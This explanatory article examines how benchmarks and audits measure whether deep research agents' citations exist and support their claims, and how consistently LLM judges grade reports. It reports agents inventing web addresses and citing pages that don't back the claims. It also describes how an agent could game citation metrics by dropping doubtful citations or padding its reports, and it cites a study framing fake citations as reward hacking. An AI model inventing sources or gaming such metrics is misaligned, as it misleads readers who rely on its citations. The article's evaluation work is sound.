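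The paper's appendix on these formulas has no rule for pages that the service can't fetch. It defines the denominator as the pairs that "undergo support judgment", which may mean that pairs with unreachable pages are excluded. Suppose a report has 40 pairs, of which four cite unreachable pages and 30 cite pages that support their statements. Its accuracy is 30/36, or 83%, if the four are excluded, and 30/40, or 75%, if they count as failures. Excluding them is fairer when a paywall blocked the service, but it also means that an agent isn't penalized for inventing an address. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the number of unreachable pages separately.

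Du and colleagues tested the original judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human verdicts on 100 pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. This is good agreement, though the second figure may rest on only about twenty pairs if the sample failed as often as the agents' citations usually do. In May 2026 the organisers switched FACT to GPT-5.4 mini. In their announcement, Du and colleagues report how well the new RACE judge agrees with human judgements, but they give no such figure for the new FACT judge.

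### Gemini and Perplexity

In the original results, no deep research agent led on both measures. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many failed pairs each report contained, calculated from the two published figures.

| System (2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations | Unsupported pairs per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.24% | 31.26 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.59% | 8.15 | 2 |
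| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.44% | 111.21 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.96% | 40.79 | 12 |

Gemini's agent produced about three and a half times as many supported citations as Perplexity's, but also about seven times as many unsupported ones. Which is better depends on the reader. Someone looking for leads on a new subject may prefer 111 supported citations and accept 25 unsupported ones. A council officer who intends to quote the report without checking every page would be safer with Perplexity's.

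Du and colleagues link Gemini's high count of effective citations to its top RACE score for comprehensiveness. Report length may explain much of the count. On ResearchRubrics, reports from Gemini's agent were about 7,500 words long and Perplexity's about 1,800. At those lengths, Gemini's agent would have about 15 effective citations per 1,000 words and Perplexity's about 17. These rates are approximate because the tasks differ, but they suggest that Gemini's agent wrote more text rather than citing more densely. Meituan recommends reporting length alongside the count for this reason.

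The results also changed between versions of the paper. According to a summary of the 2026 conference version, Du and colleagues report a citation accuracy of 78.30% with 165.34 effective citations for Gemini's agent, and 82.63% with 31.20 for Perplexity's. Perplexity's lead in accuracy fell from 8.8 points to 4.3, while Gemini's effective citation count rose by almost half. A gap of a few points in citation accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one agent cites better than another.

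### High precision with few citations

FACT scores only cited statements. Suppose report E makes 40 claims that need a source. It cites one page for each of ten claims, and nine of those pages support the claim they are cited for. Its citation precision is 9/10, or 90%, but its citation recall is 9/40, or 22.5%, so the council could verify fewer than a quarter of the claims by following the citations.

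Reports F and G are also made up. Report F cites a page for every claim, but more of its citations are wrong than report E's. Report G is like report E but four times as long.

| | Report E | Report F | Report G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that need a source | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Claims with a citation | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Claims their citation supports | 9 | 32 | 36 |
| Citation precision | 90% | 80% | 90% |
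| Citation recall | 22.5% | 80% | 22.5% |
| Effective citations | 9 | 32 | 36 |

Report G beats report F on both of FACT's measures, even though three quarters of report G's claims have no citation. The count of effective citations distinguishes report E from report F, so it makes up for some of what citation accuracy misses. But an agent can raise the count by writing more, without making a larger share of its claims checkable. Liu and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which would be 80% for report F and 36% for reports E and G.

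An agent could also improve its citation accuracy by removing doubtful citations. If report E dropped its one bad citation and kept the claim, its accuracy would rise to 100% with no benefit to the reader, and its recall would stay at 22.5%. Similarly, an agent can raise its count of effective citations by citing several pages for the same fact. FACT merges duplicates only when they cite the same page, so three good pages for one fact can count as three.

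To measure recall, an evaluator must decide which claims need a source. If the evaluator excluded eight of report E's 40 claims because they summarised earlier sections or were common knowledge, recall would rise from 9/40 to 9/32, or 28%. A strict rule like that of Liu and colleagues is simple to apply, but it can penalise a report for drawing its own conclusions. For example, the report should cite evidence for its recommendation that this particular council introduce a charge, but no page will contain the recommendation itself, which is a matter of reasoning.

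### Checking claims without citations

A claim with no citation may still have a source. Writers often cite a page once and then rely on it for several sentences. DEER, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, therefore checks some uncited claims as well. A language model splits the report into claims and sorts them into six types, which form four broader groups:

- claims with their own citation
- claims without one that rely on a source cited elsewhere in the same section or in an earlier one
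- claims that need no outside source, such as summaries of the report's own content
- claims that need a source but have none

In DEER's example, a report cites a page for the efficiency of a type of solar cell. The next sentence attributes the improvement to layers of different materials, without a citation. DEER links this sentence to the previous one, uses its citation and checks whether the page supports the explanation. A later sentence says that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. Nothing earlier in the report gives a source for this claim, so it belongs in the last group.

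In the reports Han and colleagues examined, 37.5% of the claims in the first two groups had no citation of their own. They estimate that tracing raises the share of claims DEER can check in these groups from 62.5% to about 91%. Tracing sometimes links a claim to the wrong page, but this is unlikely to make an unsupported claim count as supported, because the page still has to support it.

Suppose DEER examined report E, this time with eight of its 40 claims needing no source.

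| Claims in report E | Number | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Own citation | 10 | 9 |
| Source cited elsewhere in the report | 10 | 8 |
| No source needed | 8 | not checked |
| Source needed but missing | 12 | not checked |

DEER's main measure is the share of supported claims in the first two groups, here 17/20, or 85%. It covers twice as many claims as FACT but still leaves out the 12 that have no source. Including them in the denominator gives 17/32, or 53%. DEER separately measures how well a report provides evidence where it is needed, so the missing sources may lower the overall score, but a reader who sees only the 85% could easily miss them.

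DEER's model also makes mistakes when it checks whether a cited page supports a claim. To save money, Han and colleagues had it read only the two most relevant passages of each page. Two specialists labelled 100 claims and found that the cited page supported 82 and failed to support five. The model's verdicts on these claims were 77% accurate, whereas answering "supported" every time would have been 82% accurate. The model must have rejected some claims that the full page supported. It was more accurate, at 88.5%, on a test that included deliberately falsified claims. DEER's support scores for real reports may therefore be too low, especially when the evidence is spread across a long page.

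*ReportBench* (2025) instead checks uncited claims against the wider web. This can show that an uncited claim is probably right, but it doesn't help the council, which has only the report. DEER's approach is better for measuring how well a report documents its claims, provided that claims with no source count as failures.

*DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, also compares each statement with the sources a system lists, recording which ones the statement cites and which ones support it. These records distinguish a misplaced citation, where another listed page contains the evidence, from a statement that no listed page supports. The audit found that large fractions of statements had no support in any listed page.

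### Partial support and source quality

FACT's yes/no verdict doesn't distinguish a slightly overstated claim from one whose cited page is irrelevant. If a page says that traffic fell in the first year of a charge, and the report says that it fell permanently, the page supports part of the claim. The council would want to correct the sentence but wouldn't need a new source. Graded verdicts separate the two cases. Suppose a report has ten citations, of which six fully support their claims, three partly support them and one doesn't support its claim at all. Its precision is 60% if only full support counts and 75% with the half credit that TREC gives for partial support. Publishing the three counts would be more informative than either percentage.

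An evaluator who needs a single headline score can base it on full support and report partial support separately. Evaluators also need a rule for sentences with several citations. In the earlier example about traffic and buses, a yes/no check of each page could fail both citations unless the model first splits the sentence into two claims.

These verdicts don't show whether the source is reliable. An advertisement from a company that sells toll cameras might fully support the claim that congestion charges work. DEER therefore rates the website's reliability separately. Han and colleagues count academic journals, official statistics and authoritative institutions as reliable, and personal blogs, social media posts and unverified forums as unreliable. They also measure whether a report relies too heavily on a few sources.

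Rating the website is a useful first check, but a source's authority depends on the claim. A city's official website is the best source for the price of its congestion charge, but a much weaker one for whether the charge has succeeded. On that question, a transport economist's blog may be better than a newspaper. An evaluator could ask the judge to rate each source for the claim it is cited for, but this would require more knowledge of the subject and probably produce more disagreement.

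DEER combines support, source quality and diversity into one score for "information integrity". OpenAI's agent scored 6.97 out of 10 and Gemini's scored 5.90, but Gemini's had higher citation accuracy under FACT. The tasks and agent versions differ, so differences in scoring may not explain the reversal. But a developer can't tell from the combined score whether an agent cites weak sources or misreports good ones, and these problems need different fixes.

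### Four questions about a citation

A citation can fail in several ways, and each requires a different check.

| Question | What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | Whether the address leads to the page | The agent invented the address |
| Does it support the claim? | The text of the page | The page discusses traffic but not the fall that the report describes |
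| Is it a good source? | Who published it and what their evidence is | The page is an advertisement for toll cameras |
| Is the claim true? | Independent evidence | A later study found a mistake in the traffic data |

FACT measures whether a cited page supports the claim. It checks whether the page exists only by trying to fetch it, and a failed fetch could mean either an invented address or a paywall. Meituan points out that FACT doesn't establish a source's authority or the truth of every claim. A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, or false even if a respectable report fully supports it. Liu and colleagues also distinguish verifiability from factuality. Their measures show whether readers can check a statement's source and decide for themselves whether to trust it.

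Support is much easier to judge than truth, because the judge needs only the claim and the cited page. *DeepFact* (2026) tested PhD-level specialists on claims with known answers and found that, without assistance, they were right only 60.8% of the time. The project's AI checker reached 83.4% on its own benchmark. The benchmark's answers come with written reasons that others can audit, and later versions can correct mistakes.

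## Two audits of the pages that reports cite

When a citation checker like FACT can't load a page, the page may have gone offline or the agent may have invented its address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separate these two cases in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. A second audit, published a month later in May 2026, tested whether the pages that did load supported the claims.

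### Dead links and invented ones

Rao and colleagues extracted the web addresses from the reports already collected for DeepResearch Bench and requested each page much as a browser would. They counted an address as failing to resolve if the server returned an error or didn't respond. They didn't count "access forbidden" errors as failures, because publishers often block automated visitors from pages that people can read.

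They then look up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past copies of web pages. If the archive holds a copy from any date, they class the link as stale, meaning that the page once existed. If it holds none, they class the link as hallucinated, meaning that the address was probably invented. If the council's report cites a traffic survey that has since gone offline, an officer can still read the archived copy, but an officer who follows an invented address has no source to check.

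The collected reports contain 53,090 links. The published rates cover 23,269 of them, from the ten systems for which the team had reliable data. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't resolve, and 3% to 13% were probably invented. Here are five of the ten systems.

| System (2025) | Links | Not resolving | Probably invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
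| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

Google's agent had the highest rate of invented links of all ten systems, at 13.3%, or about 15 of the 113 links per report. It also had the highest quality score of the four deep research agents in DeepResearch Bench's original results. That score comes from RACE, which scores reports without their citations.

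The dead links could also change how we read the agent's 81.4% citation accuracy under FACT. If FACT excluded pages it couldn't fetch, and such pages were as common then as in this audit, counting them as failures would lower the figure to roughly 66%.

One product accounts for Rao and colleagues' finding that deep research agents invent links more often than models with a simple search tool (10.7% versus 4.8%). They tested only two such agents, and Google's supplied 73% of the pooled links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

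The split between stale and invented links also suggests what causes them. Four OpenAI search models produced about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, as we would expect if the agent relied on a slightly outdated search index. A fresher index would help with stale links, and letting agents cite only pages they have opened would prevent invented ones.

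### Errors in both directions

The archive doesn't hold every page, so the test will class some real pages as invented, probably recent and obscure ones most often. The test can also miss invented addresses, because some websites redirect any unknown address to their home page or show an error message that software can't recognise as one. If the archive has saved such a page, an invented address looks stale, and if the site still responds this way, the address may pass as a working link.

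Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, partly because they left out blocked pages. But when they opened a sample of blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7% were not dead, so few of the blocked links can be invented. They also acknowledge that gaps in the archive inflate the count of invented links. It seems safer to treat the rates as estimates that could be too high or too low.

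*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used an LLM judge to look up cited works on the web. Naboulsi reports that when the searches worked poorly, the judge failed to confirm works that did exist. This led to overcounting of fabricated citations, so Naboulsi treats the affected fabrication rates as upper bounds.

Google's agent wrote its reports in April 2025, a year before the audit appeared, so some of the stale links probably worked when the agent cited them.

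How an audit counts links to one website can also change the failure rate a lot. Rao and colleagues ran a second test on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Reddit, which limits automated requests, accounted for 18% of GPT-5.1's links in that test. Counting those links as live, as spot checks suggested they were, gives a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would raise it to 26.7%.

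### Repairing the links

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that checks whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy of the page. The models answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could check and replace their links before finishing.

| Model | Not resolving before | Not resolving after | Status unclear with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
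| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

Fewer than 1% of links failed to resolve after the repair, but this figure excludes links whose status the tool couldn't determine. In a browser check of 600 such links from an earlier run, 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, another 1 to 2% of each model's links are dead, which is more than the measured rate.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the main ExpertQA test, the team took links from the providers' search records, which can include pages that a model found but never cited. GPT-5.1 had 46 links per question in that test and 11 with the tool. If the "before" figures come from those records, part of the improvement comes from a change in which links the team counted.

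Access to the tool wasn't enough for GPT-5 nano, a weaker model. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. The experiment also didn't test whether the cited pages supported the claims, so a model could replace an invented address with a live page unrelated to the claim, and the link would count as repaired.

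### Three tests of each citation

The second audit covers 14 models. A program extracts the citations from each report and fetches the pages, and each citation then faces three tests:

1. Does the link work?
2. Is the page relevant to the claim?
3. Does the page support the claim?

LLM judges, calibrated against human review, decide the second and third tests. Suppose the council's report says that a charge cut traffic by 30%, and the cited page describes the same charge but gives the drop as 15%. The citation passes the first two tests and fails the third.

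For the strongest commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations were judged to support their claims. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. A reader who clicked on a few links and glanced at the headings could easily trust the report too much.

The paper reports 130 queries, but every published success rate, the share of queries for which a model produced a cited report, is a multiple of one thirtieth. With 130 queries, only multiples of 10% would fit this pattern. Each model therefore probably ran 30 queries, which would make the results less certain than they would be with 130.

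### Does more searching weaken support?

The team also varied how many times GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could call their search tools before writing.

| Tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude. The average drop of "approximately 42%" in the paper's abstract is the mean of these two figures, so it is also in percentage points. Relative to their starting rates, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude. Almost all the links still worked and led to relevant pages at every depth, so the team attributes the decline to information overload, meaning that models have more trouble stating facts correctly as sources accumulate.

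Judging by the percentages, the samples were very small. Claude's results at ten calls (92.3% working links and 74.4% support) match 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. GPT-5.4's three results at 100 calls match 42, 41 and 16 out of 43. With so few citations, one unusual report could shift a figure by many points.

The scoring rules may also have lowered the results. A strict rule lowers support at every depth, so it would produce a decline only if it had a larger effect on reports based on more searching. The audit's rule for citations could plausibly do that, because it treats a citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it. A page cited at the end of a paragraph may therefore have to support the whole paragraph. If each sentence independently had a 90% chance of support, a citation covering five sentences would pass 59% of the time, and one covering ten would pass 35% of the time.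 If more searching led to longer passages between citations, support would fall even if each sentence was as well supported as before. The team could test this by rescoring the same reports one sentence at a time.

The amount of page text given to the judge could have a similar effect. A judge given only part of a long document can miss evidence in the rest, as DEER's judge probably did, and an agent that searches more may find more long documents.

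The audit also counts uncertain cases as failures, and some judges are uncertain very often. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a scientific claim and the abstract of the paper it cited. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, accepting 34% of the claims for which the abstract gave too little information. Sadeghi and colleagues' own system fetches the full paper when it is uncertain, which it did for a third of the cases.

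Judges can also be too lenient. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test on legal documents, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the cases in which the cited passage of a court opinion didn't support the statement. So we can't assume that correcting the judge's errors would raise the audit's support rates.

### Evidence for and against overload

Information overload is still a reasonable explanation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in which separate models search, take notes and write the report, and checked each model's sentences against the material it had received. The models that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of sentences, and in one system in only 0.9%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62%. More searching gives a system more material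 to combine, and many errors seem to start at that step. But the systems used models of different strength for different jobs, which could also explain some of the difference.

Errors in the notes don't always reach the final report. In AI-Q, the main model, which assembles the report, introduced 85% of the errors in it, mostly missing or incomplete citations. When Hirsch and colleagues told this model not to use information without a citation, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, with no loss of quality under RACE, although both gains are only slightly larger than their standard errors.

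An agent with many sources may also read less of each one. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied the length of the extract that a model small enough for a laptop received from each source. When the extracts grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%. The model also made more claims, so the improvement didn't come from writing less. Larger models may do better with short extracts.

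Other results suggest that searching improves citations. *MagTrace* (2026) describes an agent that searches the scientific literature for the magnetic order of materials. Its citations are scored on whether the cited paper exists, is eligible as a source and supports the claim. The score was 0.43 for a model without search, 0.81 with one search and 0.87 for the full agent. Most of the gain came from the first search, and further work added a little more. Looking up one property of a material is a much narrower task than writing a report, so the agent has less to combine.

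More searching may also improve a report's coverage while weakening its citations. *LifeSearch* (2026) compares 12 systems on everyday research tasks and finds a correlation of 0.76 between the number of steps a system took and its rubric score. The systems used different models, so the extra steps may not have caused the higher scores. An evaluator choosing a search depth would need to keep the model fixed and measure coverage and citation support on the same reports.

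### Real papers that don't support the claim

Checking whether biomedical citations exist can reveal little. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open-weight models unsolved medical research questions and access to ten scientific databases. The models produced 4,863 citations with an identifier, such as a paper's number in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Only about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, didn't exist. Jeong's first check overcounted these more than tenfold because it treated temporary refusals by busy servers as missing records.

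A language model, GLM-5.1, then read the title and abstract of each cited work. Of the 4,649 citations it judged, 37.4% fully supported their claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% didn't support it at all. In one case, a model correctly reported that a Covid-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the ID number it gave belonged to an eye study that doesn't mention a vaccine.

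The models may invent identifiers more often than the low rate of missing ones suggests. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a made-up number in the right range will usually belong to some real paper. A made-up web address usually leads nowhere, so invention is much easier to detect in the first audit. Clinical trial numbers have larger gaps, and most of the missing identifiers from GLM-5.1, the model with the most trouble, were trial numbers.

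The 15.9% is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same set of citations and found no support for 10.6%. A person without medical training checked 50 citations, chosen to include many difficult cases, and rejected 6. GLM-5.1 rejected 18 of the same 50, and Opus rejected 11. The person may have been too easily satisfied by a paper on the right topic, or the models may have been too strict. Reading full papers instead of abstracts barely changed the share with no support, which was 16.1% in a sample of 149.

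### Why the rates differ

The two judges disagreed more about partial support than about lack of support. Opus classed 28.1% of the citations as partially supported, which leaves about 61% fully supported, while GLM-5.1 found full support for 37%. The table shows the results of applying three common rules to both sets of verdicts.

| How partial support counts | Support according to GLM-5.1 | Support according to Claude Opus 4.7 |
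|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 37% | 61% |
| As half a success | 61% | 75% |
| As a success | 84% | 89% |

The support rate for the same models' citations can therefore range from 37% to 89%. That range is wider than the gap between the worst and best frontier models in the second audit, which had support rates of 39% and 77%.

Published studies use different rules. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) counts partial support as a success for citation precision but requires full support for recall. *InsightRAG* (2026) also counts partial support as a success, but it marks references it can't verify as unsupported. *CompareDR* (2026) keeps partial support, contradiction and insufficient material as separate verdicts, and its judge is not allowed to treat a failure to obtain a page as a contradiction.

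The source of the page text also matters. Hirsch and colleagues judged AI-Q's citations against pages saved while it worked, so a page that later changed or moved behind a paywall couldn't count against it. This may be one reason AI-Q's precision of 87.6% is well above the second audit's rates. They could use the saved pages because AI-Q is open source and they had its logs. Anyone who audits a commercial agent from its reports alone has to download the pages again.

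Mistakes in extracting claims can also look like bad citations. About 11% of the claims extracted in Jeong's first analysis were only fragments of a reference, and the judge marked them as unsupported because they contained nothing to assess. Jeong corrected them before calculating the final rates.

Finally, the studies tested different systems. The links in the first audit's main test came from 2025 products, the second audit used newer models, and Jeong's models worked with specialist databases. To compare two agents' support rates, an evaluator needs to give both the same queries and apply the same rules.

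## ResearcherBench graded by two judges

Coverage scores also depend on which model grades the reports. An evaluator can measure this effect by changing only the judge and keeping the reports and criteria fixed. This has been done for ResearcherBench, a benchmark of questions about AI research.

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains 65 questions taken from laboratory discussions, interviews with leading researchers and scientific forums. One question is whether the transformer, the standard design for language models, could be rebuilt to process video and audio as efficiently as text. About half are requests for advice or a view of where a field is heading, and the rest are requests for a literature review or technical detail.

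Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted key points from papers, the original discussions and other background material, and experts checked and added to them. Annotators trained in AI then turned the points into yes/no criteria. The 65 rubrics contain 931 criteria, about 14 per question, each weighted from 1 (a useful detail) to 3 (a core finding).

The original judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave OpenAI's agent a coverage score of 70.3% and Google's 69.3%. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of claims that had a citation and the share of those citations that supported the claim. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough citation recall of 29% for OpenAI's agent and 51% for Google's, so OpenAI's agent left far more of its claims without a supporting citation despite its slightly higher coverage.

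### The same reports, two new judges

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two newer judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade the reports of three agents. Each judge checked one criterion at a time, for 5,586 verdicts in all.

| Agent | o3-mini (original) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.3% | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 70.3% | 62.0% | 77.1% |
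| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 44.1% | 57.9% | 61.8% |

Both new judges ranked Google's agent first. To check whether its lead over OpenAI's could be luck, Rao and Callison-Burch ran a permutation test on the difference between the two agents' scores on each question. If the agents were equally good, each difference could just as easily have gone the other way, so the test randomly flips the signs of the differences 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of those trials in which the average difference is at least as large as the real one.

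With Claude as the judge, Google's agent led by 7.3 points (p = 0.003). With Gemini as the judge, it led by 3.9 points (p = 0.219). Only the first lead is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The lead was smaller with Gemini, so Gemini favouring a related model doesn't explain the difference.

The two judges' results differ less than the p-values suggest, because the 95% confidence intervals for the lead mostly overlap (2.7 to 11.7 points under Claude and −2.5 to 9.7 under Gemini). But a team using only one judge would have reported either a clear winner (with Claude) or no detectable difference (with Gemini), without knowing that the result depended on the judge.

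Gemini was also more lenient than Claude. It scored OpenAI's agent 15.1 points higher, Google's 11.8 points higher and Grok's 3.9 points higher, so we can't convert one judge's scores into the other's by adding a constant. Grok's reports had the most unmet criteria under Claude, so a judge that was equally lenient to everyone would have raised Grok's score the most. Grok's increase may have been the smallest partly because its reports were the shortest, which gave Gemini less text to accept as close enough to meeting a criterion.

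On individual questions, the judges often disagreed about which agent did best. They ranked the three agents in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions (23%), compared with about 17% expected from random rankings.

### Cohen's kappa

The two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the 2,793 combinations of report and criterion. The published figures imply that Claude marked about 60% of the criteria as met and Gemini about 71%. If they had given their verdicts at random at these rates, they would have agreed on 54.2% of the combinations, with both marking the criterion as met in 42.6% (0.60 × 0.71) and as unmet in 11.6% (0.40 × 0.29).

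Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.785 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542), or 0.53. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Statisticians usually call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every verdict is the same, so it is best to report both kappa and raw agreement. In a separate test on chemistry exams, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge matched the human grader on 93% of verdicts for one criterion, yet kappa was 0 because a judge that always said yes would have matched just as often. On ResearcherBench, the two judges agreed least on Google's reports, which were the best. Kappa was 0.40 and raw agreement was 75.4%, compared with 0.65 and 82.9% for Grok's reports.

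In the original check of o3-mini, its agreement with experts looks weaker once we allow for chance. Xu and colleagues compared its verdicts with experts' on ten reports and found an F1 of 0.79, or 0.80 with weights. They call this high agreement, citing a scale meant for kappa, which corrects for chance. Their figures imply that the experts passed about 63% of the criteria, so a judge that passed every criterion would have had an F1 of about 0.77. On the same figures, o3-mini's kappa is just under 0.5.

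### Mentioned or well argued

Rao and Callison-Burch also sorted the criteria by keywords in their wording, with some criteria falling into several groups.

| Type of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mention | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All | 2,793 | 21.5% |

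Among the larger groups of criteria, the judges disagreed most on whether a report had assessed strengths and limitations. They disagreed less on whether it mentioned something, and least on enumeration and depth. But the enumeration figure comes from only nine criteria and four disagreements, and criteria about depth may not simply check whether something is present. By itself, this breakdown is modest evidence that argument is harder to judge than content.

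RubricAtlas, the study of Chinese financial reports, provides a more direct comparison. Wang and colleagues had two judges check 989 reports for required content and, separately, for ten kinds of flawed argument. On content, the judges agreed on 85.4% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. Across the ten kinds of flaw, the median kappa was 0.16 and the highest was 0.29. For the rule on how a report handles its sources' qualifications, the first judge found 341 violations and the second found 25, with only eight in common.

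The wording of the rules probably explains some of this gap. The content checks state exact conditions, while the flaw rules leave the judge to decide when a claim is "overstated". One judge also used less reasoning effort on the flaws. More precise rules might narrow the gap, but people would first have to agree on what counts as an overstatement.

A coverage score therefore measures what a report contains more reliably than how well it argues. Two judges will usually agree on whether the council's report gives the cost of running a congestion charge, but they are much less likely to agree on whether it weighs that cost fairly against the fall in traffic. If a rubric includes both kinds of criteria, the evaluator should publish a separate score for each, because a combined score doesn't show which part is uncertain.

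### Checking single criteria

The agreement rate between two judges doesn't show which of them is right when they disagree. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which compares judges' verdicts with careful human ones. It has 1,615 cases that each pair a research report with a criterion, drawn from ResearcherBench, ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II, plus 843 coding cases. Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

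The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50. On the research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 91.4. The human labellers averaged 94.5, but their labels helped determine the correct answers. This gave them an advantage, which makes Gemini's result more impressive.

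These scores are compatible with the weaker agreement on ResearcherBench. If two judges are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on only about 79% of verdicts. Peng and colleagues found that the three leading models made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16.1%. Some models accepted partial evidence, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. A vote among different models should therefore correct many errors. Repeated votes by one model stopped helping after about three to five, because they can't remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

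Telling the judges to be strict didn't reliably help either. Four of six models judged research reports less accurately when the prompt required a report to meet the criterion explicitly and completely.

RuVerBench is somewhat easier than the benchmarks it draws on because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that depended on subjective preference. An evaluator who uses the complete rubrics still has to grade them.

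The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4% of absent items but rejected only 0.1% of present ones. With that judge, a report that covers 50% of its criteria would score about 55% and one that covers 80% would score about 82%, so the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 27. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes, so rewriting a few criteria might remove many of them.

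### Scoring reports singly or comparing them

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested judges that had no rubric. They assembled 331 sets of two, three or four reports on the same question, mostly similar in length and quality. The correct order initially came from the scoring methods of DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench, which use LLM judges. Three annotators with PhD-level training then ranked each set. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped sets on which they couldn't reach a consensus.

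Judges did better when they compared reports side by side than when they scored each one separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points for pairs, 26.0 for sets of three and 28.4 for sets of four. Models that scored reports separately gave many of them exactly 80 or 85 out of 100, which produced ties. But when judges compared reports, changing the order moved accuracy by up to 7 points.

This result doesn't count against coverage scores, which add up many narrow verdicts instead of asking for one overall number.

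Liu and colleagues also classified 52 wrong verdicts from difficult cases:

| Class of error | Share | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric misalignment | 63.5% | Rewarded qualities that the rubric doesn't include |
| Knowledge error | 7.7% | Rejected a true fact as false |
| Citation blindness | 7.7% | Overlooked missing or invented references |
| Structure or length bias | 7.7% | Mistook length and layout for depth |
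| Other | 13.5% | Gave no reasoning |

In one knowledge error, a judge mistook a Chinese unit meaning 100 million for a billion and dismissed a film's real box-office record as invented. In a case of citation blindness, the judge noted that a report's references might not be real but still preferred the report for its specific figures.

The largest class may reflect the rubrics as much as the judges. One ResearcherBench question compares two ways to improve a small language model: reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger model. A report by GPT-4o with search earned 10 of the rubric's 18 points, and Perplexity's earned 6. But all three judges preferred Perplexity's, partly for its recent sources and concrete results.

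But eight of the 18 points were for criteria about the advantages of distillation, and Perplexity's report, which gave a balanced comparison, earned none of them. The judges were counted as wrong because they hadn't seen the rubric and didn't guess that its writers favoured one side. They would probably have reached a different verdict if they had seen it, but we still wouldn't know whether a one-sided case was the better answer.

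### Keeping only the criteria that judges agree on

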